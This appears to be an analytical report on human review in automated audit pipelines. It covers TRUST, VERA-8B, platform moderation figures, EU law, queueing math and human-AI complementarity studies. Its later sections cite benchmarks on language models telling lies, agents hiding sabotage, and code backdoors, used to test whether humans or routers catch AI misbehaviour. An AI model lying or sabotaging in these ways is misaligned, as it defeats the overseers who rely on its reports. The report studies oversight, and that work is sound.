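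Those rules don't settle how many traces need a person. Each trace has one segment that states the goal and at least one that states a strategy, and Huang and colleagues list both kinds among the things human experts verify. If experts checked every goal, every trace would need a person. But the rules also allow a model judge to check these segments, depending on the expertise needed, and model judges do so in a worked example. Huang and colleagues split the integration of x²eˣ into eleven segments and assign five to programs, six to model judges and none to people. Programs therefore get 45% of the segments, well short of the planned 60–70%. This is the only complete assignment that Huang and colleagues work through, and one easy calculus problem is too little to test the planned shares.

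The number of human reviews is larger still, because several people vote on each escalated segment. TRUST's numerical example uses five voters, so escalating 5–10% of segments means an average of 2.5 to 5 human votes per ten-segment trace.

### VERA-8B and the filings it could not settle

Liu and Chen (2026), in *VERA-8B*, measured how many whole documents an automated system would send to people. They trained VERA-8B, a small language model, on companies' filings with the US Securities and Exchange Commission. It flags up to nine kinds of audit risk, such as weak internal controls or doubts about whether the company can stay in business. Its input includes only text from before any enforcement action. Of 1,960 filings, Liu and Chen used 1,352 for training, 199 to select the model, 99 to calibrate its confidence and 310 for the final test. No company appears in more than one of the training,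 validation and test sets.

For every risk it reports, the model must name the category, point to a numbered passage, quote a phrase from it and explain the connection. If it finds no supported risk, it returns an empty list. A rule-based check then confirms that the output has a valid format, the categories are on the list, the passage numbers exist and the quoted phrases occur in the filing. It also rejects any output that reports no risks but contains a flag.

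An exact quotation is not enough, as the words "material weakness" may describe a current problem, one that the company has already fixed, or nothing more than standard legal wording. Liu and Chen therefore compiled a rulebook from US auditing standards and patterns in past enforcement cases. A phrase e counts as evidence for risk category k only if

G_k(e) = q(e) · s_k(e) · v_k(e) · (1 − z(e)) = 1

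Here q is 1 if the quotation is exact, s_k is 1 if the section and context fit, and v_k is 1 if the phrase supports this particular kind of risk. The last term, z, is 1 if the phrase only describes the past or a completed repair. Failing any one of these checks is enough to reject the evidence.

The system then determines whether a person needs to review the filing. Its confidence score compares the probability the model assigns to reporting a risk with the probability it assigns to reporting none. The system uses the calibration filings to turn this score into a set of plausible verdicts. If the set contains only "risk" and every flagged category has evidence that passes the rulebook, the system reports the risk automatically. If the set contains only "no risk" and the output is valid and has no flags, the system clears the filing. Everything else goes to manual review, including confident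 findings with poor evidence.

| Route | Filings | Share | Model errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic finding of risk | 76 | 24.5% | 5 |
| Automatic clearance | 182 | 58.7% | 0 |
| Manual review | 52 | 16.8% | 4, before any review |

The human share would be 16.8%. Liu and Chen give a selective risk of 1.94%, and the last column is calculated here from that figure and the model's overall accuracy of 97.1%. The selective risk corresponds to 5 errors in 258 automatic decisions. (Six errors among all 310 filings would also round to 1.94%, but selective risk normally counts only the automatic decisions.) All 182 clearances were right, so the five errors must be among the 76 findings, an error rate of 6.6%. The model made nine errors in total, so the other four went to manual review. Reviewers would have found the model right on 48 of their 52 filings.

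All the automatic findings had evidence that passed the rulebook, and Liu and Chen do not explain how five of them could still be wrong. The labels come from the same rulebook, so the test mostly measures whether the model applies it correctly. It doesn't show whether an experienced auditor would agree, and Liu and Chen report no human verdicts on the 52 reviewed filings.

The mix of filings also affects the results. Judging by the published precision and recall, 94 of the 310 test filings, or 30%, contained a supported risk. If only 3% did, and the system treated each kind of filing as it did in the test, the human share would fall slightly, to 13.8%, but about half of the automatic findings would be false alarms. An auditor who tracked only the human share would miss the increase in false alarms.

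Liu and Chen wanted to certify the system, but the upper bound on how often it wrongly clears a case exceeded their target, so they issued no certificate. They publish neither the bound nor the target, but the small samples may well be enough to explain the failure. Under the binomial bound that Jung and colleagues use, zero errors in 182 clearances is still consistent with a true error rate of up to about 1.6% at 95% confidence.

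The bound is looser with the other samples. If all 99 calibration filings had been decided automatically without error, the limit would be 3.0%. Five errors in 258 automatic decisions allow a true error rate of up to 4.0%, and five in 76 findings allow one of up to 13%. Liu and Chen deserve credit for reporting the failure, since the 1.94% alone would look like a guarantee.

### What large platforms report

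Social media companies run tiered review on a far larger scale, and the EU's Digital Services Act makes them publish figures on it. Meta's *Digital Services Act Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025) covers the EU from January to June 2025. In that period, Facebook removed 23.8 million pieces of user content, excluding advertisements and sales listings. Automated systems made 19.3 million of these removals, or 81.3%.

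| Reason for removal | Removals | Automated | Not automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spam | 10.94 million | 99.4% | 0.6% |
| Nudity and sexual activity | 2.88 million | 93.6% | 6.4% |
| Hateful conduct | 0.92 million | 49.1% | 50.9% |
| Bullying and harassment | 1.36 million | 14.7% | 85.3% |
| Violence and incitement | 0.68 million | 11.1% | 88.9% |
| All reasons, including others | 23.80 million | 81.3% | 18.7% |

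Spam accounts for nearly half of the removals. Without it, the share that is not automated rises from 18.7% to 34.2%. A wave of spam would therefore make the pipeline look more automated even if the reviewers had the same amount of work. Automation also varies across Facebook, accounting for 96.9% of account terminations but only 52.5% of removals from Marketplace, its section for buying and selling.

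Social Media Today reports a higher figure for TikTok, which removed around 104 million uploads in the first half of 2026, 94.1% of them without human review. The outlet reports 93.8% for the second half of 2025, and TikTok said that 97.6% of its automated decisions were confirmed as correct. Mobile Marketing Reads' *TikTok EU users reach 178 million* reports about 112 million removals in that period, including comments for the first time. If the 97.6% applies to all of the automated removals, around 2.5 million of them were not confirmed as correct.

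TikTok's remaining 6% or so is not directly comparable to TRUST's 5–10% because the two shares have different denominators. The platforms' figures are shares of removals, whereas an auditor's human share is a share of all cases that enter the pipeline. The platforms' figures omit posts that a program or a person checked and left online, so the true human share could be much lower or somewhat higher.

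A company can also choose to send every case in one category to human review. Meta reports that it manually reviews all notices of allegedly illegal content, and Facebook users sent 653,888 of these in the same six months. Duplicates receive the decision from the original review. The Digital Services Act does not require manual review, since Article 16(6) lets platforms process such notices automatically if they tell the sender.

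Complaints add further cases. The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) reports almost 50 million decisions that platforms reversed in two years. On Facebook, Meta received 2.25 million complaints about removals of ordinary content in the first half of 2025 and restored 786,034 items. That is about 9.5 complaints for every 100 removals in the period, although some of the complaints concern earlier removals.

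### When the law requires a person

European law requires human involvement in some decisions, however confident the automated system is. If a fraction f of cases must go to a person and the threshold escalates a fraction h of the rest, the human share is f + (1 − f)h. With a 10% legal requirement and VERA-8B's 16.8% escalation rate, the human share would be 25.1%. These laws govern decisions that affect people, so they apply to an audit pipeline only when its verdict determines such a decision.

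Under Article 20(6) of the Digital Services Act, a platform may not resolve users' complaints against its decisions solely by automated means, and appropriately qualified staff must supervise the outcome. The rule has applied to the first group of very large platforms since late August 2023 and to other online platforms since 17 February 2024, with an exemption for most small companies. At Facebook's rate of complaints, it would affect roughly one removal in ten. An automated system may still sort the complaints and suggest answers, and the Act sets no minimum time for a person to spend on each complaint.

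Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law, has applied since 25 May 2018. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if that decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them, such as the refusal of a loan. The article allows exceptions where the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand human intervention and contest the result, so the share of cases that reach a human reviewer depends partly on how many people ask.

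A pipeline can still fall under Article 22 of the GDPR even if a person signs off on the result. In the SCHUFA case of December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit agency's automated score can itself be the decision if a lender relies heavily on it. The same reasoning could apply to a model judge if staff nearly always accept its verdicts.

Article 14 of the AI Act covers systems the law classes as high-risk, including many used in hiring, education and credit scoring. Providers must design these systems so that a person can understand their limits, override an output and stop the system. The article generally does not require a person to review every case, so a pipeline that sends few cases to people could still comply. The exception is remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a database, where at least two competent people must separately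 confirm a match before anyone acts on it. EU or national law can waive this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum.

These Article 14 duties do not apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but the EU postponed them shortly before that date, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, July 2026). They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to high-risk uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by EU safety rules, such as medical devices.

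## How long an audit takes

Huang and colleagues give a time for each stage of a typical TRUST audit:

| Stage | Time |
|---|---|
| Splitting the trace into segments | 2.1 s |
| Choosing reviewers | 0.3 s |
| Sending them the segments | 1.5 s |
| Rule-based checks | 0.1 s |
| Model judges | 3.0 s |
| Human experts | 60–300 s |
| Counting votes | 0.2 s |
| Finalising the verdict | 0.4 s |

In Huang and colleagues' analysis, an audit without human experts takes 7.5 s in total, because the rule-based checks run alongside the model judges. A single model takes about 5.2 s. They give a total of 60–300 s for an audit with human experts, but that range covers only the human stage, and the other stages add at least 4.5 s. Their latency analysis names no hardware, model or set of traces, so these look like planning figures rather than measurements.

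Suppose a tenth of traces need a person, as Huang and colleagues expect, and human review takes 180 s, the middle of their range. Those traces take 184.5 s each, so the mean over all traces is 0.9 × 7.5 + 0.1 × 184.5 = 25.2 s, while the median is 7.5 s. No trace takes about 25 s, since nine in ten finish in 7.5 s and the rest take more than a minute. Anyone promising a delivery time therefore needs percentiles.

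The share of traces that need human review could also be far above a tenth, such as the 40% or 65% calculated earlier for ten-segment traces. The table assumes that human review times are spread evenly between 60 and 300 s.

| Traces that need a person | Mean | Median | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.3 s | 7.5 s | 7.5 s |
| 10% | 25.2 s | 7.5 s | 184.5 s |
| 40% | 78.3 s | 7.5 s | 274.5 s |
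| 65% | 122.6 s | 119.9 s | 286.0 s |

These times cover a single pass. When TRUST finds a fault, it has the model redo the faulty part and audits the new version, for up to five rounds by default. The first audit and five repeats take 45 s in total without people and more than 18 minutes if every pass needs a person, excluding the time the model takes to redo its work. Voting adds more delay. Reviewers submit their votes in scrambled form and reveal them only after the submission period closes, so that nobody can copy the majority. The table omits both the submission and reveal periods, although human reviewers would need a submission period of minutes.

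Two of the times also conflict with other figures for TRUST. In the 2025 paper, Huang and colleagues write that splitting a trace with GPT-OSS-20B can take 30–90 s per step. If they mean each of the five steps in their splitting procedure, the total is 2.5 to 7.5 minutes, compared with 2.1 s in the newer table. Every trace would then take minutes, even without human review. Huang and colleagues suggest using a small model trained only for splitting, or ready-made templates for common kinds of reasoning such as proofs and debugging. The 2.1 s figure may be based on a method like these, but the newer latency analysis doesn't mention one.

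The other conflict is over how long human review takes. The table of stages lists 60–300 s, but the 2026 paper's comparison of the tiers lists "min-hrs". If a tenth of traces went to human review and it took two hours on average, the mean audit time across all traces would be about 12 minutes, while the median would still be 7.5 s. Both review times could be right if reviewers spend a few minutes on each segment and the hours include waiting for a reviewer to be free.

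### Waiting for a reviewer

The table of stages doesn't include that wait. In Huang and colleagues' example of a reviewer's earnings, one person audits 60 segments an hour for 24 hours. At 60–300 s per segment, a person can audit 12 to 60 an hour, so this reviewer would have to work at top speed without a break, and any delay would create a backlog.

Erlang C, a formula that the Danish engineer A. K. Erlang published in 1917 for telephone exchanges, gives the average wait. It assumes that cases arrive at random, join a single line and stay in it until a reviewer is free. Review times vary, with many short ones and a few long ones (an exponential distribution). Let A be the number of cases arriving per hour, m the number one reviewer can finish per hour, and c the number of reviewers. The load L = A/m is the average number of reviewers at work. The probability that a new case has to wait is

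C = [Lᶜ/c! × c/(c − L)] / [Σ Lᵏ/k! + Lᶜ/c! × c/(c − L)], with k running from 0 to c − 1

and the mean wait is

W = C / (cm − A)

With 100 escalations an hour and five minutes per review, each reviewer can handle 12 cases an hour (m), and the work would keep 8.33 reviewers fully busy (L). Nine reviewers can handle 108 cases an hour, 8 more than arrive. The probability that a new case has to wait is 0.76, so the mean wait is 0.76/8 of an hour, or 5.7 minutes.

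| Reviewers | Time spent working | Cases that wait | Mean wait | 95% of cases wait less than |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 93% | 76% | 5.7 min | 20.4 min |
| 10 | 83% | 49% | 1.5 min | 6.8 min |
| 11 | 76% | 30% | 34 s | 3.4 min |
| 12 | 69% | 18% | 14 s | 1.7 min |

The tenth reviewer adds only 11% to the team's capacity but cuts the mean wait by about three quarters, because the spare capacity grows from 8 cases an hour to 20. Similarly, a small increase in cases can make the wait much longer. At 105 escalations an hour, nine reviewers have a mean wait of 18 minutes. At 108 they have no spare capacity, so they can't make up the time lost whenever a reviewer is idle, and the backlog tends to grow for as long as the load lasts. A pipeline with 1,000 cases an hour reaches this point when the share sent to human reviewers rises from 10% to 10.8%. Ten reviewers could still handle that load,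 with a mean wait of 3.3 minutes.

A stricter error target can therefore require a much larger team. In Jung and colleagues' test with unfamiliar chatbots, the share of cases left undecided rose from 27.9% to 44.6%. With 1,000 cases an hour and five-minute reviews, that increase would raise the minimum number of reviewers on duty at any moment from 24 to 38. Keeping even nine reviewers on duty day and night takes about 38 employees working 40 hours a week, before allowing for holidays and sick leave.

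The formula also treats all reviewers as interchangeable, but TRUST's experts include physicians, attorneys and software developers. If twelve reviewers are split evenly among three specialties, each specialty has four people and gets a third of the 100 cases. The mean wait then rises from 14 s to 103 s with the same workload and staff, because an attorney may be idle while medical cases wait.

Waits also depend on how much review times vary and when cases arrive. If every review took exactly five minutes, the waits in the table would be roughly half as long. But if all 100 cases arrived together at the start of the hour, as they might after a batch job, the average wait with nine reviewers would be 25 minutes, even if each review took exactly five minutes.

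### Routing by queue length

A fixed threshold escalates the same kinds of cases whether reviewers are idle or an hour behind. *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (Lykouris and Weng, 2024) proposes a rule that takes the queue into account. They cite 2023 Facebook figures of 60 billion posts a month and about 15,000 reviewers, or 4 million posts per reviewer each month. In their model, an AI system provisionally keeps or removes each post and decides whether to send it to a person. The provisional decision applies until a reviewer reverses it, so a wrong one does more harm the longer the post waits.

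Average capacity can be a misleading guide to whether reviews will finish in time. In one example, all the posts arrive early on, when no reviewers are working, and the reviewers start only after people have stopped looking at the posts. Over the whole period there are enough reviewers for every post, yet none gets a review in time. An audit team that works office hours has the same problem if its clients need answers overnight.

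Their rule weighs the expected harm of leaving a post to the AI system against the length of the queue. The harm is r × ℓ, where r is the expected loss per period from the better of the two provisional decisions, and ℓ is the number of periods in which people see the post. The system sends the post to a person if the harm times a fixed weight exceeds the number of posts of the same type already waiting. For example, if the weight is 1 and people see the post for 48 hours, an expected loss of 0.2 per hour gives a score of 9.6, so the post joins the queue if no more than nine of its type are waiting. An expected loss of 0.05 per hour gives a score of 2.4, so the post joins only if no more than two are waiting.

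When a reviewer is free, the system picks a post from the type with the longest queue, after adjusting for how hard each type is to review. Separate queues would be wasteful with thousands of types, so Lykouris and Weng also have a version that combines types with similar review times.

They compare policies with an idealised benchmark that has the same limited staff but reviews its chosen posts without delay. If the AI system decides everything, or people review everything, the average loss above this benchmark can grow in proportion to the longest lifetime of a post. Under their queue-aware rule, it grows at most with the square root of that lifetime. If posts stay visible 100 times as long, the excess loss can grow 100-fold under the first two policies but only about tenfold under the rule. They also report that the rule did substantially better in simulations than rules that ignore congestion.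 The analysis assumes that reviewers are always right, whereas TRUST assumes a human error rate of 30%.

A queue-aware rule sends fewer cases to people in busy hours, which raises the selective risk. The guarantee from *Trust or Escalate* covers only the threshold that passed the test, so an auditor who lowers the threshold to shorten the queue loses the guarantee. An auditor can still safely escalate more cases than usual when reviewers are idle. Auditors could certify two thresholds in advance, perhaps one for 5% errors in normal hours and one for 10% in busy hours, and record which one applied to each case.

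### Measured times for automated cascades

*CTO* (Mayoral-Vilches, 2026) measures how much time a cascade saves when both stages are automated. The model it tests, also called CTO, is a cybersecurity model with about 4 billion parameters from the company Alias Robotics. In its fast mode, the model chooses between fixed options and returns probabilities without writing text. In its slow mode, it writes a short explanation and a label. The cascade uses the fast mode for every case and the slow mode only when the fast mode's answer is uncertain. No person takes part, so the times don't measure human review.

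The percentages in the table are balanced accuracy, the average of the share of bad cases caught and the share of good cases passed.

| Task | Fast mode | Slow mode | Cascade | Sent to slow mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing, 1,000 emails | 61 ms, 92.5% | 635 ms, 60.1% | 65 ms, 92.9% | 8 (0.8%) |
| Risky behaviour by AI agents, 236 records | 81 ms, 73.7% | 568 ms, 77.4% | 133 ms, 75.4% | 22 (9.3%) |
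| Java code review, 251 cases | 111 ms, 84.1% | 616 ms, 88.8% | 335 ms, 90.2% | 90 (35.9%) |

The cascade is about 90% faster than the slow mode for phishing but only 46% faster for code review. The mean time is

t = t_fast + p × t_slow

where p is the share of cases sent to the slow mode. For code review this gives 111 + 0.359 × 616 = 332 ms, close to the measured 335 ms. The cascade would lose its advantage if it escalated more than 82% of the code cases.

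Escalation contributed very little to the phishing result. The slow mode was much worse at this task than the fast one, and sending it eight emails raised balanced accuracy by only 0.4 points. The fast mode had been fitted to labelled emails, and without that fitting it classified every email as safe. A simple check of web domains and hosting, with no neural network, reached 91.8% balanced accuracy. It caught fewer phishing emails than the cascade (83.8% against 92.6%) but raised far fewer false alarms (0.2% against 6.8%).

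In code review, the cascade had the highest score because each mode caught errors that the other missed, but its 1.4-point lead over the slow mode is within the statistical uncertainty. Although the mean doesn't show it, escalated cases take longer than if they had gone straight to the slow mode, because they go through both modes (about 111 + 616 = 727 ms). This affects more than a third of the code cases.

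A cascade can even be slower on average. For questions about malware reports, Mayoral-Vilches used the fast mode to select half of each report's fields and then sent every case to the slow mode. This took 1,372 ms, compared with 750 ms for the slow mode alone, and was no more accurate.

When humans review flagged cases, the length of an audit depends more on how many cases the cascade flags than on the milliseconds it takes to run. In the code test, it flagged 133 of 251 cases, including 19 false alarms. Mayoral-Vilches intends a flag as a request for review. If a person spent five minutes on each flagged case, human work would average 2.6 minutes across all 251 cases, several hundred times the cascade's running time per case.

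### Meeting a time limit

Huang and colleagues (2025) propose three ways to shorten the delay but do not test them. The simplest is to assign more reviewers than necessary and use whichever votes arrive first. Suppose a segment needs five votes and review times follow the queue model, with a mean of five minutes. The slowest of five reviewers takes 11.4 minutes on average. If seven people review the segment, the fifth vote arrives after an average of 5.5 minutes.

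But the extra reviews lengthen the queue. If twenty segments are escalated each hour and each needs five votes, twelve reviewers handle the 100 reviews with a mean wait of 14 seconds. With seven votes each, there are 140 reviews an hour and the mean wait rises to about 13 minutes, more than twice the time saved. The real wait would probably be longer, because the reviews for a segment enter the queue together and Erlang C assumes separate arrivals. Spare reviewers therefore help only when the team has plenty of idle time. Using the fastest votes also favours people who approve everything without reading it, a problem Huang and colleagues discuss elsewhere in the paper.

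Another proposal is to let a model judge decide any case that has waited too long for a human reviewer. With nine reviewers and 100 cases an hour, 39% of cases would wait more than five minutes if all cases stayed in line; with ten reviewers, 9% would. Removing the late cases shortens the wait for the others, so the share going to models would be smaller than these figures. But if 120 cases arrive each hour, nine reviewers can handle at most 108, so models have to decide at least a tenth of all cases.

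Escalated cases are the ones the automated tiers failed to settle. Suppose those tiers decide 900 cases with 5% errors, and models then take over 30 of the 100 escalated cases from human experts and get 40% of them wrong. The automated tiers now have 57 errors in 930 decisions, or 6.1%, which misses a 5% target. Huang and colleagues would let models replace experts only on simple segments, such as calculations and straightforward steps. That is safer, but TRUST should already have sent those segments to programs or model judges, so removing them would hardly shorten the experts' queue.

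The third proposal is to release the automated verdict immediately and withdraw it if human reviewers disagree. This removes the wait for the client without adding work for the reviewers. If a tenth of cases go to reviewers and the provisional verdict is wrong in 30% of these, the auditor has to withdraw 3% of all verdicts. With nine reviewers and 100 escalations an hour, clients would rely on each wrong verdict for almost 11 minutes on average, with 5.7 minutes in the queue and 5 in review. Shortening the queue still matters because the harm from a wrong verdict can grow until it is withdrawn, as it does in Lykouris and Weng's model.

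Releasing a provisional verdict works only if the client can undo whatever it led to. A tutoring program can correct an answer ten minutes later, but by then an AI agent may have deleted files or transferred money. It may also have built further steps on the provisional result, which it must then redo. Huang and colleagues would make medical and financial audits wait for the human verdict and allow provisional results in tutoring and creative writing. But the field is only a rough guide to the stakes, since a medical audit may include a draft that nobody has acted on yet, and a tutoring service may send out final grades. Holding back only the verdicts that trigger an action the client cannot reverse would be more precise.

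## What human review adds to accuracy

Escalating a case improves an audit when the machine's verdict is wrong and the reviewer's is right. It does damage when the machine is right and the reviewer is wrong. If both are right or both are wrong, it makes no difference to accuracy. The gain from escalation is therefore

gain = cases corrected − cases spoiled = h × (a_H − a_M)

where the first two terms are shares of all cases, h is the human share, and a_H and a_M are the accuracy of people and of the machine on the escalated cases. If an auditor escalates 100 of 1,000 cases, and reviewers correct 25 wrong verdicts and spoil 10 right ones, accuracy rises by 1.5 percentage points.

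Reviewers who are worse than the machine on average can still help if they are better on the cases they receive. The gain in accuracy cannot exceed the share of cases sent to people times the machine's error rate on those cases. If TRUST sends 5–10% of segments to people and its model judges would get half of those wrong, perfect reviewers would raise accuracy by 2.5 to 5 percentage points.

### Fact-checking the uncertain cases

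Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, measured all three quantities on 1,918 sentences from answers by Gemini, Google's language model. Their AI rater searched the web, quoted evidence and judged whether each sentence was accurate. They ran it 50 times per sentence, took the most common verdict and measured confidence by how often the runs agreed. Separately, 475 people recruited online rated the same sentences without AI help, with an average of 5.5 ratings per sentence.

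The AI rater was right on 87.7% of sentences, a single person on 75.1%, and the raters' majority vote on 80.6%. When people decided the sentences where the AI's confidence was 0.62 or lower, overall accuracy rose to 89.3%. The middle row of the table is this report's own calculation from the other two rows.

| AI confidence | Sentences | AI right | Human majority right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.62 or lower | 280 | 60.5% | 71.3% |
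| Above 0.62 | 1,638 | about 92% | about 82% |
| All | 1,918 | 87.7% | 80.6% |

Escalating 280 of the 1,918 sentences (14.6%) to people raised overall accuracy by 0.146 × (71.3 − 60.5), or 1.6 points. This corrected a net of about 30 sentences and took about 1,540 human ratings. People were less accurate on the uncertain sentences than on the rest, so an auditor who measures reviewers on ordinary cases will overestimate their accuracy on escalated ones.

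The gain depends on having several raters. If a single rater were 5.5 points less accurate than the majority on the uncertain sentences too, the gain would fall to about 0.8 points. Jain and colleagues also chose the 0.62 threshold on the same sentences they used to measure the gain, which slightly inflates the result. But a range of thresholds below 0.74 improved accuracy, so the finding does not depend on that exact threshold. The reference labels came from more careful human raters, and any mistakes they shared with the ordinary raters would make the ordinary raters look more accurate than they were.

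### A large opportunity and no average gain

A much broader study found no such gain. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people on 3,957 items from eight datasets. The items included factual questions, dangerous plans by AI agents, lies told by language models and sabotage hidden in an agent's work. Three people usually judged each item, and their most common answer counted as the human verdict.

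The human verdict was right on 62.5% of items, and Anthropic's model Sonnet was right on 65.3%. Only the human verdict was right on 12.7% of items, and only Sonnet was right on 15.5%. A perfect router, which picks the right answer whenever either side has it, would therefore reach 65.3 + 12.7 = 78.0% accuracy.

A real router has to send people the 12.7% of items they would correct without sending too many of the 15.5% they would get wrong. If it sends 60% of the first group and 40% of the second, accuracy gains 7.6 points and loses 6.2, for a net gain of 1.4. If it sends only half of the first group and still 40% of the second, the net gain is close to zero.

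Shi and colleagues tested several routing rules in each of 260 configurations, which combined a dataset, a confidence signal, a way of rescaling that signal, and a pairing of people with a model. Even with the best rule for each configuration, accuracy averaged 0.3 points below that of the people or the model alone, whichever was more accurate. They picked the best rule using the test items, which makes routing look better than it would in practice. But the comparison is strict, because an auditor may not know beforehand whether people or the model will do better on a dataset.

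They also trained routers to predict when Qwen3.5-9B, a smaller open model, would be wrong, using its internal activations or additional training. For each dataset, the table shows the best of four methods, selected for this report after the results were known.

| Dataset | Qwen | People | Best trained router | Perfect router |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attune, preferences between two replies | 41.0% | 46.1% | 48.3% | 62.1% |
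| BBEH-Safety, reasoning | 40.3% | 39.9% | 44.1% | 56.7% |
| CulturalBench, cultural knowledge | 61.5% | 71.2% | 71.4% | 81.4% |
| FACTS, factual questions | 7.9% | 80.4% | 80.4% | 81.7% |
| Liar's Bench, lies by models | 36.9% | 46.9% | 47.7% | 53.9% |
| Diff-Aware, fair treatment of groups | 48.3% | 37.9% | 48.3% | 65.5% |
| SafeAgentBench, dangerous plans | 76.9% | 84.7% | 85.5% | 90.8% |
| SHADE-Arena, hidden sabotage | 63.8% | 61.0% | 66.7% | 83.8% |

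Even with this hindsight, no router beat the better source by more than 3.8 points, while a perfect router would have gained up to 20 points. On FACTS, people were right ten times as often as Qwen, so the best policy was to send everything to people.

The perfect router overstates what a real router could achieve, however. If two people answer yes-or-no questions by tossing separate coins, each is right half the time, and at least one is right on 75% of questions. No router can use the extra 25 points, because nothing distinguishes the lucky answers from the wrong ones. Several of the datasets have only a few possible answers, so part of the 12.7% is probably luck of this kind. How much of it a good router could recover is unknown.

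Routing by content did no better than routing by confidence. Shi and colleagues gave GPT-5.4-mini a list of the kinds of question on which people had beaten AI in an earlier study. After reading only the question, the model chose whether to answer it or send it to a person. This was 1.1 points worse than using GPT-5.4-mini for everything, averaged over the eight datasets, and 6.9 points worse on CulturalBench. TRUST also routes by content, so this result suggests that its rules would need testing on each new kind of case.

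Sonnet's and Gemini's errors were more correlated with each other (about 0.6) than with people's errors (about 0.4). On the test items, a perfect router would reach 74.9% accuracy when choosing between the two models, and 78.1–79.1% when choosing between one model and people. A second model judge is therefore a weaker substitute for human review than the models' similar accuracy would suggest.

### Why the two studies disagree

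Jain and colleagues' confidence score worked well for the one task they studied. The AI rater's accuracy fell from about 92% above the threshold to 60.5% below it, while people's accuracy fell much less. Shi and colleagues used either the model's stated confidence or the agreement among five sampled answers. Stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.73 for Sonnet and 0.68 for Gemini, so many wrong answers ranked above right ones. They also fitted each threshold on a mixture of datasets and applied it to all eight datasets, including two that were not in the mixture, but a threshold that suits one kind of text may not suit another.

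The choice of cases also matters. Jain and colleagues sampled sentences from realistic conversations, most of which their AI rater handled correctly. Shi and colleagues accepted only datasets on which a screening model scored below 70%. They rejected several because models already did too well, including a test for hidden backdoors in code with 95.8% accuracy. This selection leaves room for people to improve on the model, but it also removes most of the easy cases that a router could safely leave to the model. An audit queue with mostly easy cases would be more like the sample Jain and colleagues used.

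An auditor can find out which result applies by having people judge a batch of escalated cases without seeing the machine's verdict, then comparing both sets of verdicts with a reliable reference. A hundred cases can be enough if the difference is large. Suppose the reviewers are right on 25 cases the machine got wrong, and wrong on 10 it got right. The net gain is 15 cases, with a standard error of about √35, or 5.9, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. If the reviewers are right on only 15 of the machine's errors, the net gain of 5 equals its standard error, and the auditor needs more cases.

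Comparisons between unaided and AI-assisted raters are easy to get wrong. Shi and colleagues first had 7.26 unaided ratings per question on FACTS but about 3.15 AI-assisted ones. Larger panels vote more accurately, so the AI help looked worse than it was. On CulturalBench, their software silently dropped 25.8% of the unaided responses because of slight differences in how people formatted their answers. It dropped 0.08% in one of the assisted groups, whose interface restricted what people could type. The researchers corrected both problems, but either could have reversed a conclusion about human review.

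### What reviewers see before they decide

By the time a pipeline escalates a case, it already has a machine verdict and often a written explanation. Showing these to the reviewer can remove the independent judgement that made escalation worthwhile. In one test, Shi and colleagues showed people up to three candidate answers from Sonnet, each with a short reason. They randomised the order and left out confidence scores to discourage people from simply following the model's top answer.

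Overall human accuracy hardly changed, falling from 62.5% to 61.7%. But on the items Sonnet got wrong when answering alone, human accuracy fell from 36.7% to 20.6%. The table, calculated here from the published rates, divides all the items by who was right.

| Who was right | People unaided | People shown candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 49.8% | 54.6% |
| Only people | 12.7% | 7.1% |
| Only Sonnet | 15.5% | 10.7% |
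| Neither | 22.0% | 27.6% |

The help cut by almost half the share of Sonnet's errors that people could correct, and a perfect router would now reach only 72.4% accuracy. The reviewers' overall accuracy barely changed, so an auditor who tracked only that would hardly have noticed the loss.

Another method split each task into parts and had people fill in those where Gemini's answers were uncertain. It raised overall accuracy to 64.5%, but accuracy on the items Gemini got wrong still fell from 36.2% to 21.8%. On CulturalBench, Gemini had already filled in 96% of the parts, so people mostly checked its answers. People recognised 89.7% of the detailed unsafe plans in SafeAgentBench without help, but only 81.2% when they saw Sonnet's candidates and 84.9% with Gemini's method.

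Deference may not explain the whole loss. Shi and colleagues did not establish that people had been assigned to the conditions at random. The assistants also had no web search, although the comparison models could search on two of the datasets. On FACTS, where search matters most, Sonnet's candidates lowered human accuracy by 26.3 points, perhaps because the candidates were poor. Still, when Sonnet's first choice was wrong and another candidate was right, only 11% of those who picked a listed candidate chose the right one on Liar's Bench, and 16% did on Attune.

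Combined accuracy rose from 89.3% to 91.3% when Jain and colleagues showed people search results and quoted evidence but withheld the AI's reasoning, verdict and confidence. If the same 280 sentences went to people, they judged about 85% of them correctly, up from 71.3%. Showing the verdict and confidence led people to rely on the AI too much.

As the raters gained practice, however, the evidence stopped helping, and the more suggestive kinds of assistance became harmful. An audit team should therefore repeat the test with its experienced reviewers. In the meantime, it is safer to give reviewers the source documents and relevant passages, and to hide the model judge's verdict until they have recorded their own.

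### TRUST's test with students

Huang and colleagues tested TRUST's human tier by having 15 computer science doctoral students audit solutions to ten school maths problems, with reasoning traces from DeepSeek-R1-8B and GPT-OSS-20B. The results use two measures, F1 and the Brier score. F1 combines the share of flags that are correct with the share of cases that should be flagged and are, and a perfect score is 1. The Brier score is the average squared difference between a stated probability and the outcome. The best score is 0, and always answering 50% gives 0.25.

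| Method | F1 | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Single models, six tested | 0.30–0.50 | 0.486–0.890 |
| People alone | 0.77 | 0.34 |
| TRUST with all three tiers | 0.89 | 0.074 |
| TRUST with traces split at random | 0.40 | 0.49 |
| TRUST with short or long fixed segments | 0.40 | 0.49 |

Huang and colleagues conclude that combining programs, models and people works better than people or models alone. The last two rows make it hard to attribute this improvement to the human reviewers. When the traces were split differently, F1 fell to 0.40, well below what people achieved alone. Huang and colleagues say these variants all used GPT-OSS-20B, which leaves open whether the same people took part. If the same people did, the way of splitting the trace mattered more than having people in the system, but if not, the comparison changed both the splitting method and the human involvement.

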